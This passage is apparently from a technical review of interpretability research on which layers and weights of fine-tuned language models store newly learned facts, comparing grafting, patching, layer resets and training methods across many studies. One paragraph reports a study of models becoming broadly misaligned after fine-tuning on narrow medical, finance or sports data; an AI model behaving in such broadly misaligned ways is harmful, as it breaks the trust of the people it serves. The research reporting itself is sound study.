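Activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, copies activations instead. If these come from the residual stream, they bring along everything the earlier layers added. Let h₁₁ and h₁₂ be the original model's stream after layers 11 and 12, h′₁₂ the fine-tuned model's stream after layer 12, and f′₁₂(h) what the fine-tuned layer 12 adds when it receives h. Then the two methods do this:

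patching: h₁₂ becomes h′₁₂

grafting: h₁₂ becomes h₁₁ + f′₁₂(h₁₁)

Suppose fine-tuning changed only layers 5 and 12, and each now adds 2 units toward the right answer. Patching the stream after layer 12 transfers 4 units, which overstates layer 12's contribution because 2 of them come from layer 5. Patching after layer 8 transfers 2 units, even though fine-tuning didn't change layer 8. Grafting layer 12 transfers 2 units, and grafting layer 8 transfers none.

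Grafting can miss layers that only work together. If layer 12 needs layer 5's changes to work, for example, grafting either one alone will fail. The researcher has to graft both, and there are too many combinations of layers to test them all. A grafted layer also receives input from a model it did not train with, and Nief and colleagues found that the combined model sometimes put most of its probability on common words such as "the".

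### Two routes to a co-star

Nief and colleagues fully fine-tuned four small models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The training data described 1,000 invented films with real actors. Each film appeared in up to ten short texts made from templates, half in the style of articles and half in the style of questions and answers. The researchers tested each model by giving it one actor and asking for the co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable, because the models often spread probability across an actor's name, a film title and a word like "the".

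They first grafted all layers at once and varied only the tokens:

- With fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name, GPT-2 XL got 28% right. Nief and colleagues call this route enrichment: the model adds the new information to the residual stream while it reads the name, and the original weights pass it on to the end of the prompt.
- With fine-tuned weights only at the last token, Gemma got 53% right, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. They call this route recall. The original weights have read the name and know nothing of the film, so the fine-tuned weights at the last token must supply the co-star themselves.
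- With both, all four models recovered all or nearly all of their fine-tuned accuracy.
- With fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two places, accuracy was close to zero, about the same as in the original models.

The models differed in which route they relied on. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment route and did much better than the others when every token except the last had fine-tuned weights. Nief and colleagues suspect that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, tokens between the name and the last token can also extract the answer from an enriched name and pass it on. All four models were fine-tuned on the same data, so these differences come from the models.

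How well a single route works also depends on the training and the scoring. When Nief and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in ordinary text, the overall pattern stayed but each route alone became weaker, so part of the redundancy may come from training hard on a narrow set of facts. Each route was also weaker under stricter scoring. In a more natural test, they trained Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five rewordings of each. The two places together again recovered nearly everything, though either alone recovered less than it had with the invented films.

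These results show which tokens the fact is located at, not which weights store it. The same MLP in layer 10 processes "Brad", "Pitt" and "with", so the two routes could share weights, and knowing a route's position in the prompt isn't enough to delete it.

### The recall route, matrix by matrix

Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models to find which weights recall facts. A model that learns "Tom Cruise starred in a film with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete the sentence when it starts with Hartnett. They trained one model on pairs of actors in one order and a second model on both orders. Both learned the task, but only the second learned the answers in the order tested. They then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last token.

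In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs and the attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The output matrix converts what attention has gathered into what it adds to the residual stream, and leaving it out cut accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of the attention weights hardly mattered as long as they came from a model that had learned the task. So the late MLPs seem to do much of the recalling, but they depend on getting the right input from attention.

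An experiment that froze parts of the model gives stronger evidence that new facts are stored in the MLPs. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. The model learned 94.1% of the new facts when only the MLPs could change, compared with 94.6% when everything could change. When only attention could change, it learned 1.0%, although it still picked up the question format. Changes to attention may help a model recall new facts, but in this setting they stored almost none without changes to the MLPs. The learning rate suited full fine-tuning, so a longer or more aggressive run might store more facts in attention.

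### Early and late layers support different inferences

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, asked where a model must store a new fact to draw conclusions from it, which is harder than reciting it. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on facts about 20 invented people, and built two kinds of question that combine a new fact with an old one.

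In the first kind, the model has to use the new fact before an old one. It learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then has to say which language people speak in John Doe's city. It must get from John Doe to Tokyo (new) and then from Tokyo to Japanese (old).

In the second kind, the model needs the new fact for the second step. It learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. It must get from the temple to Tokyo, using a fact it already knew, and then from Tokyo to John Doe, using the new one.

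Feng and colleagues estimated how much each MLP and each attention part contributed by multiplying its change in weights by the gradient of the right answer's log probability:

score = (gradient with respect to the original weights) · (new weights − original weights)

This approximates grafting that one component but takes less compute. For the first kind of question, the high-scoring components were early- and middle-layer MLPs at the person's name. For the second kind, they were late MLPs at the last token, with some in late attention. Nief and colleagues found much the same two places.

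The reason is probably that a transformer runs its layers once, in order. If a late layer is the first to produce "Tokyo", too few layers remain to turn it into "Japanese". In the temple question, "Tokyo" never appears, and the model only produces it partway through the layers. By then the early layers have already run, so the model can't use a link from Tokyo to John Doe stored there.

Feng and colleagues tested this by keeping either the first 24 or the last 8 layers at their original weights. In one version, they froze those layers during training to test where the model can store a fact. In the other, they trained all the layers and reset some afterward to test where ordinary fine-tuning had stored it. The scores below are the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 9.5.

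| Layers at their original weights | "Lives in" facts | Conclusions from them | "Mayor" facts | Conclusions from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
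| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

The model could learn every fact perfectly with either the early or the late layers frozen, so a test of recall alone would have shown no difference. But with the early layers frozen, it could draw almost none of the conclusions about language from those facts, and with the late layers frozen, almost none of the conclusions about mayors.

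Feng and colleagues read the reset rows as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts in all layers but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. The claim that facts are stored in all layers is well supported, since the model still ranked the right answers well above chance after 24 layers were reset. The claim that the early and middle layers hold a disproportionate share is less certain, because 24 layers are three-quarters of the model and resetting that many would do more damage even if the facts were evenly spread. The damage also depended heavily on the kind of fact. The rank rose to 5.10 for "lives in" facts but only to 0.95 for "mayor" facts.

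Hase and colleagues found that knowledge editing can overwrite a fact at almost any layer. Feng and colleagues agree that the model will learn the new fact, but their results suggest that the choice of layer affects what else it can infer from that fact, and they recommend editing at every depth.

Their experiments are small, and the effect is fragile. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo learned the facts as well as at 0.000003 but drew far fewer correct conclusions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same kind of inference more weakly, especially on the mayor questions.

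### When the middle layers miss the new fact

Dai and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B a harder test than OLMo's, which may explain why Qwen scored only 12.4% on chained biomedical questions while OLMo's conclusions about languages were nearly perfect. In the biomedical test, both facts in the chain were new, and the model had to produce the exact answer instead of ranking 20 options.

In their layer maps, the activations that helped most when copied elsewhere came from two clusters, one in the early layers and one in the late layers, and both helped when copied into the middle layers. Copying any activations into the late layers did not help. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves new facts at both ends of the model, where they suffice for direct recall, while the reasoning that should combine them happens in the middle. As a control, they copied activations from an unrelated fact,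 which raised accuracy only to 19.4%, far less than copying the right ones did. The gain therefore comes mostly from the information in the activations, though this method, like causal tracing, can't show which weights supplied it.

Dai and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method. While the model learned each fact, an extra term in the loss pulled the activation at the entity's name halfway through the layers toward the activation three-quarters of the way through. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models, with no loss of direct recall. They chose the two depths in a small pilot on one of the Qwen models and kept them for the other three models. The gains in those three are better evidence for the explanation than the copying results, because the layers used for copying were picked after seeing which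 worked best.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) adds a case in which a new fact replaces an old one. Placing the correct linking entity into the activations of layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy on the second reasoning step from 3–6% to 20–26% without any training. Placing it in late layers had no effect. Fine-tuned models could state the replacement fact. But at layer 24, the activation for the linking entity was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before training. The second reasoning step often still used the old fact, so in these cases fine-tuning had added the new answer without removing the old one.

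### The order of the training data

Feng and colleagues also asked how a model learns to use new facts. They suspected that this happens when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already stored. Suppose a model has stored the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo. If it is then trained on a sentence saying that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, it can lower its loss by learning to retrieve "Tokyo" and convert it to "Japanese". If it is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored fact to retrieve and can only memorize the sentence.

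To test this, the researchers invented an inference that no model could have seen. They paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and made up the words "dax" and "wug", so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained three versions of OLMo on facts and implications for 80 names, eight times each, in a different order for each version: facts first, implications first, or both shuffled together. All three versions learned the training data. The researchers then trained each version on "dax" facts about 20 new names and tested it on the corresponding "wug" implications, which it had not seen.

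The versions trained on facts first or on shuffled data did much better than the one trained on implications first. The implications-first version still did somewhat better than chance, and Feng and colleagues don't know why. In the other three models, the effect of order was weaker, and it disappeared at some settings.

A second experiment separated the skill from the facts. They took the change in weights from the implications stage alone and added it to a model that had learned different "dax" facts:

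grafted weights = weights after the different facts + (weights after the original facts and implications − weights after the original facts)

The graft improved the model's average rank on implications of the different facts from 9.13 to 1.13. A control graft, from a model trained on the implications without ever learning the facts, improved it only to 8.38. So the added weights held a way of using "dax" facts in general. The graft also improved the rank of the original implications from 8.55 to 3.30, so the weights held some memorized answers too.

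In the final stage, all three versions learned the same facts by the same method, but how much they could infer from those facts depended on the weights left by earlier training. The experiments did not measure whether the order of the data changed which layers stored the facts.

### The layers that change most

A different kind of study, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, seems to give a simpler answer. It concludes that the stable middle layers absorb new knowledge, while the top layers are highly changeable and overwrite old information. The study compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, the activations of the two versions were nearly identical for the first 56 layers, with a similarity score (CKA) above 0.98, which then fell to about 0.94 by the end. In a separate fine-tuning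 run on the 13-billion-weight model, the change in weights roughly doubled from the early layers to the last.

None of these measurements concerns new facts. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to follow requests, and the tests were general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The measure of weight change counted only the attention matrices, so it missed the MLPs, where nearly all the learning of new facts took place in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Billa's runs with equalized updates also suggest that unequal step sizes alone can produce a tilt toward the output in some models.

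The claim about the middle layers rests on two further experiments. The first exchanged blocks of layers between the original and tuned versions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers in the 13-billion-weight model lowered accuracy by 0.001 and 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to show where knowledge is stored. The second experiment trained LoRA on one part of the stack at a time, and the effect was large. In the 7-billion-weight model, training a single middle segment gave 37.5% on grade-school math problems, against 28% for training all layers. That is a good reason to train the middle layers to improve arithmetic, but it doesn't show where a model would store a fact like Ada Marlow's birthplace.

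### Why "which layer" may have no single answer

Two more findings make it less likely that a fact is stored in a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced the steps by which models compute a fact. It found several routes to the same answer, and each route skipped layers and needed more than one step. The paper leaves open whether models use the spare routes in normal operation or only when an experimenter forces them to.

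The location may also shift during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work on continued pretraining in which the ability to extract a new fact formed first in the middle and deeper layers. The lower layers began to enrich their own representation of the fact only later. Where a researcher finds the fact could therefore depend on when training stopped.

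Which layers a model needs for a fact learned in ordinary fine-tuning depends on what it has to do with that fact. After the last eight layers of OLMo were reset, the model could still recall mayors' names almost perfectly when the question named the city, but it lost nearly all of this ability when the question named a landmark instead.

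## Does changing the training data change the location?

New facts are stored in several places in a model, and the training data may partly determine which ones. To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher would train copies of one model with the same method, changing only the data. Several studies come close, but most varied the skill or style being taught, and only a few taught new facts.

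Early evidence that data matters came from image models. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to new data by training one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest. Training the first layers worked best when the images had changed, for instance because of blur or noise, and training the last layers worked best when the labels had changed. An early layer can correct for blur before it affects later layers, while a late layer can attach new labels to features that the network already computes.

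A new fact fits neither case neatly, because it can involve both an unfamiliar name in the input and an unfamiliar answer in the output. The experiment also showed only which layers were best to train while the others were frozen. Ordinary fine-tuning may not change those layers the most.

### Skills and facts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, compared training on skills with training on facts. They fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and tracked each task's circuit, the set of components and connections the model relies on for that task. Each component is a single weight matrix, and each attention head has its own.

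To test a connection between two components, the researchers replaced the activation it carries with one from a different input and measured how much the model's output changed. This is the connection's effect. Circuit distance adds up how much the effects changed during training:

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect after training − effect before training|

Suppose a circuit has two connections, and training reduces the first one's effect from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the second one's from 0.1 to 0.4. The circuit distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because much of the effect has shifted from the first connection to the second.

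Chen and colleagues trained Mistral on the skills of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text (induction) and reversing a list. They also trained it on facts from two datasets, FEVER and zsRE, such as the name of Angela Merkel's husband.

| Training task | Gain in accuracy | MLP matrices in the circuit | Attention distance (× 10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (skill) | 23.6 points | 6% | 1.65 | 0.84 |
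| Reversing lists (skill) | 33.6 points | 9% | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 15.5 points | 41% | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 18.5 points | 56% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that skills depend on attention, which shifts a lot during training, and that knowledge depends on MLPs, which mostly stay in place. The makeup of the circuits supports this, since the fact tasks used far more of the MLP matrices. The distances support it less well, because attention moved more than the MLPs in all four tasks, including the two about facts. The MLPs moved roughly half as far in training on facts as in training on skills, but attention moved less too.

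Part of the difference may come from how much the model had to learn. Mistral improved more on the two skills than on the two sets of facts, and in another of the paper's experiments, circuits generally moved further for tasks the model was initially bad at. Circuit distance is also a sum, and attention has many more components than the MLPs, which may raise attention's total.

A small MLP distance doesn't mean the MLPs stored little. If the model already relied on an MLP for facts of this kind, the MLP could store another without becoming more important to the circuit. Chen and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as new information entering components that stay in use. That would fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model could learn nearly all its new facts when only the MLPs could change.

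Circuits can also move when the model learns nothing useful. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral to choose between "he" and "she" on 500 examples it already got right. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, and the circuit moved by 0.80 in attention and 0.89 in the MLPs.

The amount of data made little difference. Increasing the training set for one skill from 500 to 100,000 examples changed the attention distance from 1.57 to 1.50 and the MLP distance from 0.66 to 0.65. Mixing in other tasks had a larger effect. Training on induction alone gave distances of 1.43 and 0.64, and adding data to preserve ten other tasks raised them to 1.85 and 0.86.

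A circuit found before training can therefore be a poor guide to which components to train. For arithmetic, training only the 800 components in the original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones.

### The same upward shift in three domains

*L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) used causal tracing to compare Llama 2 7B with versions fine-tuned for commonsense reasoning, math and code. It adapted the method by adding noise to random tokens, not just the subject's name, and by scoring the whole answer. Early layers had the largest effects in the original model, but the effects were more concentrated in later layers after fine-tuning.

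They conclude that knowledge from pretraining is mainly in the early layers and that fine-tuning moves knowledge for specific tasks toward later layers. But all three domains produced the same shift, which suggests that changing the data doesn't change the location. The comparison is loose, because different teams made the math and code models, so the models differed in more than their data.

The scaling of the effects creates a further problem. Each layer's effect was divided by the total for all layers, so a layer's share can fall while its effect stays the same. For example, if restoring early layers recovers 4 points of probability and restoring late layers recovers 2, the early layers have a 67% share. If fine-tuning then raises the late layers' effect to 6 points and leaves the early layers' effect unchanged, the early share drops to 40%, although the model relies on its early layers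 as much as before.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used LoRA to train one layer at a time on math problems, and found that training later layers improved math more and did less damage to general knowledge. The gains and losses were only about one or two percentage points, and the experiment again tested a skill rather than new knowledge.

The paper's method, L2-LoRA, builds on these results by penalizing changes to early layers more heavily. After commonsense training, Llama 7B scored 23.1% on MMLU with ordinary LoRA and 28.3% with L2-LoRA, compared with 29.8% before training. Guessing would give 25%, so these scores are weak evidence that the penalty preserved knowledge.

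### Nearly the same weights for different datasets

The best-known evidence against a strong role for data comes from Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*. Alignment here means fine-tuning a model on examples of good answers so that it becomes a helpful assistant. They wanted to know which weight matrices mattered most for this. (The paper calls each matrix a layer, so its "layers" are smaller than the ones described here.)

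They first fine-tuned a model and then froze all its weights. Next, they used gradient descent to find how much of each matrix's change to keep:

weights used = original weights + γ × change from fine-tuning

Each matrix has its own γ between 0 and 1. If the model needs a matrix's change to predict the training answers, its γ should end up high. Shi and colleagues ranked the 225 matrices in Llama 2 7B this way and counted the top 75% as important. They then measured how similar two such sets were:

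overlap = matrices in both sets / matrices in at least one of them

Each set includes most of the model, so even random sets would have an overlap of about 0.60. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.60 to 1.

| What changed between the two sets | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.91–0.92 |
| The dataset, in Llama 2 7B | 0.90–0.91 |
| The dataset, in Mistral-7B | 0.89–0.93 |
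| LoRA or full fine-tuning, on the same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| The starting model | 0.70 |
| Everything (two random sets) | about 0.60 |

An overlap of 0.90 means that two sets of 169 matrices share about 160. Changing the dataset altered which matrices were in the set hardly more than repeating the procedure with a different random seed. Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning made a larger difference, and changing the starting model made the largest.

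But models learned much the same thing from all three datasets. LIMA, No Robots and Alpaca-GPT4 all consist of general requests with good answers, and LIMA has only 1,000 examples. Shi and colleagues explain the overlap by saying that alignment gives a model similar abilities whichever dataset is used. They also cite earlier work in which alignment mostly changed stylistic words and not the knowledge in the answers. Their method picks out the matrices that help predict the answers in the datasets, so it may mostly find where a model stores the habit of answering like an assistant.

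The word "important" also overstates the results. Freezing a random quarter of the matrices during training lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 44.6% to 44.2% or 44.0%, depending on the random choice. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter raised it to 45.8%. None of these tests measured whether the model had learned a new fact, so the overlap is very weak evidence about where the model stores new facts.

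Other studies used more varied data. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers that fine-tuning changed most with the layers the model needed most. In transformers with up to 14 billion weights, the largest changes were near the output and the most necessary layers were near the input, for most of the tasks tested. In state-space models, which process text without relying on attention in every layer, the largest changes were in the middle. The location of the largest changes therefore depended more on the architecture than on the task.

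Abbes and colleagues also point out that Shi and colleagues used only one measure of layer importance. Two measures can put the important layers at opposite ends of the same model, so high agreement between datasets on one measure doesn't show that the learning happened in those layers.

Data on different subjects can also teach the same behavior. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied a 36-layer model that became broadly misaligned after training on medical, finance or sports data. The subject of the data barely changed where the misalignment showed up. For medicine and finance, the activations shifted most in the misaligned direction at layer 23. For sports, layers 23 and 35 were practically tied, with shifts of 0.0731 and 0.0732.

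The pattern has exceptions even among skills. In *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026), the important layers were consistent across datasets when models learned to revise text, but not when they learned to predict why a writer had made a revision.

Results about skills may not apply to facts. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* found a few layers that models needed for math both before and after several kinds of further training. Removing these layers cut math accuracy by as much as 80% but reduced factual recall much less. If skills and facts depend on different layers, fine-tuning may also store them in different places.

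### The same facts in two kinds of text

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) ran the most direct test with new facts. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. They then wrote the same facts in two ways.

One version of the training data stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other only implied each fact. For example, a passage might say that Copperton is colored green, that two other cities are colored red and blue, and that Andoria's capital is green. The model can't learn this fact just from how often "Andoria" and "Copperton" appear together, because the other two cities appear with "Andoria" just as often.

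Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly after training on either version. On harder questions the results were very different:

| Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Questions that chain two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect passages | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

After training on plain statements, the model gave the capital almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". It seems to have learned much more about which words go together than about what the statements meant.

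Zhang, Li and Wu looked for where each model had stored the facts by resetting layers to their original weights, starting from the input in one test and from the output in another, and noting where accuracy dropped. In the model trained on plain statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mostly on the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple choice depended on the lowest third. In the model trained on indirect passages, both depended on the lowest third.

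The facts, the starting model and the training method were the same, so this is good evidence that the form of the text can change which layers a model needs for a new fact. But the experiment is small, with 40 facts. The indirect passages also mention extra cities and colors, so they differ from the plain statements in more than directness. As with any reset, a drop in accuracy may come partly from a mismatch between old and new weights.

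A further test suggests that a fact's location doesn't make it usable. Zhang, Li and Wu trained only about the lowest third of the layers on the plain statements. The model again answered every simple question, but got only 51.2% on multiple choice and 40.5% on chained questions. Training tended to store these facts in the middle layers. Restricting it to the early layers overrode that tendency, but the facts were hardly any more useful there.

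Changing the training method helped, but less than changing the text did. The researchers trained all the layers on plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds, and trained on the same statements again. This raised accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on chained questions, still far below the scores from indirect passages. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the reset raised accuracy on chained questions from 61.3% to 66.2%, while indirect passages raised it to 74.6%.

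Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that models store usable facts only in the lowest third of the layers. This is probably too strong, since Feng and colleagues' model needed its last eight layers to draw conclusions from new facts about mayors.

### Position in the text and depth in the network

The form of the data can also change where in a sentence a fact becomes readable, as distinct from which layer holds it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and applied probes at different words. When each person had one biography with its facts in a fixed order, the probes often couldn't read a fact until the model had processed the text leading up to it. With several reworded biographies per person and the facts in different orders, the probes could read the facts at the person's name.

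Suppose Ada Marlow's date of birth always comes just before her birthplace, Tromsø, in the training data. The model can learn to produce "Tromsø" from her name, the date and the wording of the sentence together. Rewording and reordering the text makes the date and the wording unreliable clues, so her name becomes the only clue that is always present.

Being able to read a fact at the name doesn't show which layer stores it. The same weights process every word, so the position in the text where a fact is readable can change while the fact stays in the same place in the network. Zhang, Li and Wu did find a difference in layer depth.

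Experiments on much smaller models give a clue to how varied text affects the weights. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) trained four-layer transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols placed in some of ten types of background sequence. More variety slowed learning. With very little variety, the model could fail to recall a fact in a type of sequence where it hadn't seen that fact, depending on how the types differed.

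Behnia and colleagues traced these failures of recall to two matrices outside the layers: the one that turns tokens into vectors at the start and the one that turns vectors into predictions at the end. Improving either matrix alone didn't restore recall, but improving both helped. They also found that weights capable of perfect recall existed however little variety the data had, but the data influenced whether training reached them. This fits the point that many settings of the weights can fit the same training examples, though these models are far too simple to show which layers of a large model would change.

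### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Earlier training data can affect how a model uses a new fact, even when the training on that fact is identical. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both copies then had the same training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

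Both copies learned the new capitals, completing the trained form of statement correctly for 99.5% and 99.7% of the countries tested. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training data, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%. The statement-only copy still got 0% after four times as much training on the new facts.

The earlier facts didn't have to be true. When Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital in the first stage, the model later retrieved the new capitals in 68% of cases, averaged over two unfamiliar forms of prompt, compared with 1% for statements alone. The model had learned how to respond to a kind of prompt, separately from any particular answer.

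To find what was missing, the researchers reran the list prompt on the copy that had failed, but replaced the layer 4 activation just before the answer with the one from a normal statement. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. An activation from a statement about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the replacement wasn't supplying the answer. Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect. The fact was already in the weights, but the model failed to retrieve it when given the list prompt.

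In both copies, the activations for the list prompt and the normal statement were similar in the early layers. In the later layers, they diverged in the copy trained only on statements but stayed much closer in the copy trained on five forms. The earlier data had therefore changed how the later layers processed the prompt. The study didn't test which weights stored the capitals, so it doesn't show that the facts themselves had moved. Feng and colleagues, who studied the order of training data, similarly found that earlier training changed what a model could do with new facts.

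This complicates tests that locate facts by resetting or copying weights. A researcher who used only the list prompt would conclude that the first copy had never learned the capitals. Similarly, when Zhang, Li and Wu reset the middle layers and the model began to fail on simple questions, the reset may have removed the facts or only the model's way of retrieving them to answer a question. Testing each reset with several forms of prompt, including the one used in training, would help to separate these explanations.

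### How much of the evidence concerns new facts?

| Study | What differed in the data | What the training taught | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Type of task, amount and mixture | Skills, and facts the model may have known | Changes in circuits |
| Zhang, Xie and Zhang | Domain | Skills | Effects of restoring activations, and gains from training single layers |
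| Shi and colleagues | Dataset of example answers | Mostly style | Which weight changes helped predict the answers |
| Abbes and colleagues | Task | Skills | Size of weight changes, and loss after skipping a layer |
| Zhang, Li and Wu | Wording of the same facts | New facts | Accuracy after resetting layers |
| Behnia and colleagues | Variety of contexts | Artificial facts, from scratch | Recall after replacing parts of the model |
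| Jang and colleagues | Earlier training on other facts | New facts | Retrieval, and effects of replacing activations |

Most of the evidence that different training data changes the same layers concerns skills or style. There is less evidence about new facts added to an existing model, but it suggests that the data matters. Zhang, Li and Wu found that the wording of a fact changed which layers the model needed to answer simple questions. Feng and colleagues' reset experiment adds some support, because the damage to recall depended on whether the facts were about homes or mayors.

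Both results are about how a fact is expressed, including whether the new name comes first or last in the sentence, and don't test whether the fact's topic affects where it is stored. To find out whether a model stores facts about viruses in different layers from facts about films, researchers would have to teach it both kinds of fact in the same sentence patterns, with equally unfamiliar names and answers, and then reset the same layers.

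## Does changing the training method change the location?

A training method can affect where a model stores new knowledge by preventing some weights from changing, so that the knowledge has to be stored in the others. It can also let every weight change but move some further than others. In the two-weight example, an equal step on both weights shifted part of the learning from the late weight to the early one.

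Freezing some weights limits where a model can store new knowledge, so the open question is how well it can learn with the rest. When training can change every weight, researchers have to find out where the knowledge went, but many have measured only how much the weights or activations changed.

### Equal steps in every layer

Billa tested whether activations change most near the output because the late layers need to change or because training takes larger steps there. The 240 training runs covered 15 models and all used text from Wikipedia.

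Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths, from a tenth of the way up the stack to the top. The main measure was Procrustes distance, which here ranges from 0 (no change) to about 1.41 (unrelated activations). Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A slope of 0.5 means the line rises by 0.5 between the bottom of the stack and the top.

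The slope was positive in all but one of the 190 ordinary runs. These runs used five setups: full fine-tuning with one learning rate for all layers, full fine-tuning with lower rates in the early layers, LoRA, training with the bottom half of the layers frozen, and training with frozen normalization weights (small weights that rescale activations). But a positive slope doesn't always mean that the last layers changed most. In Pythia-160m with frozen normalization weights, the change was 0.643 a quarter of the way up and 0.294 at the top.

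Billa's equal-step control rescales each layer's update after every training step:

new update = 0.001 × (size of the layer's weights / size of the update) × update

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose two layers each have weights of size 50. If training would give the late layer an update of size 0.2 and the early one an update of size 0.01, the control rescales both updates to size 0.05 and keeps their directions. If late layers change most only because their updates are larger, the slope should disappear.

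With next-token prediction, the result depended on the model:

| Model | Attention and MLP within a layer | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | One after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Side by side | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Side by side | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | One after the other | 0.219 | 0.099 |
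| Pythia-1.4B | Side by side | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In OPT and GPT-2, a layer's MLP takes the residual stream as input after attention has added to it. In CodeGen and Pythia, attention and the MLP take the same input and their outputs are added together. Among the small models, equal steps made the slope steeper when the MLP came after attention and flatter when the two ran in parallel. Among the larger models, the gap between OPT and Pythia narrowed from 0.296 to 0.166 and reversed, with Pythia now steeper. The arrangement of attention and the MLP therefore can't explain the pattern in general.

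The layers of Pythia-160m also differed greatly despite the slope of zero. With equal steps, the activations changed by 0.373 near the bottom, 0.956 at 40% of the way up and 0.479 at the top. In ordinary training, they changed by 0.114, 0.088 and 0.278 at the same points. Switching to equal steps moved the largest change from the top of the model to the middle.

This is good evidence that the training method can affect which activations change most, but part of the new pattern may come from training the model much harder, rather than from sharing the steps out equally. Billa chose the step size to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, yet the activations 40% of the way up Pythia changed eleven times as much as they did under ordinary training.

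The runs also differed in how learning rates varied by layer, but this doesn't matter much. The ordinary runs in the table used lower rates in the early layers, which could have produced a slope. Fitting the same line to Billa's runs with one rate for all layers gives about 0.52 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for Pythia-160m, almost the same as before.

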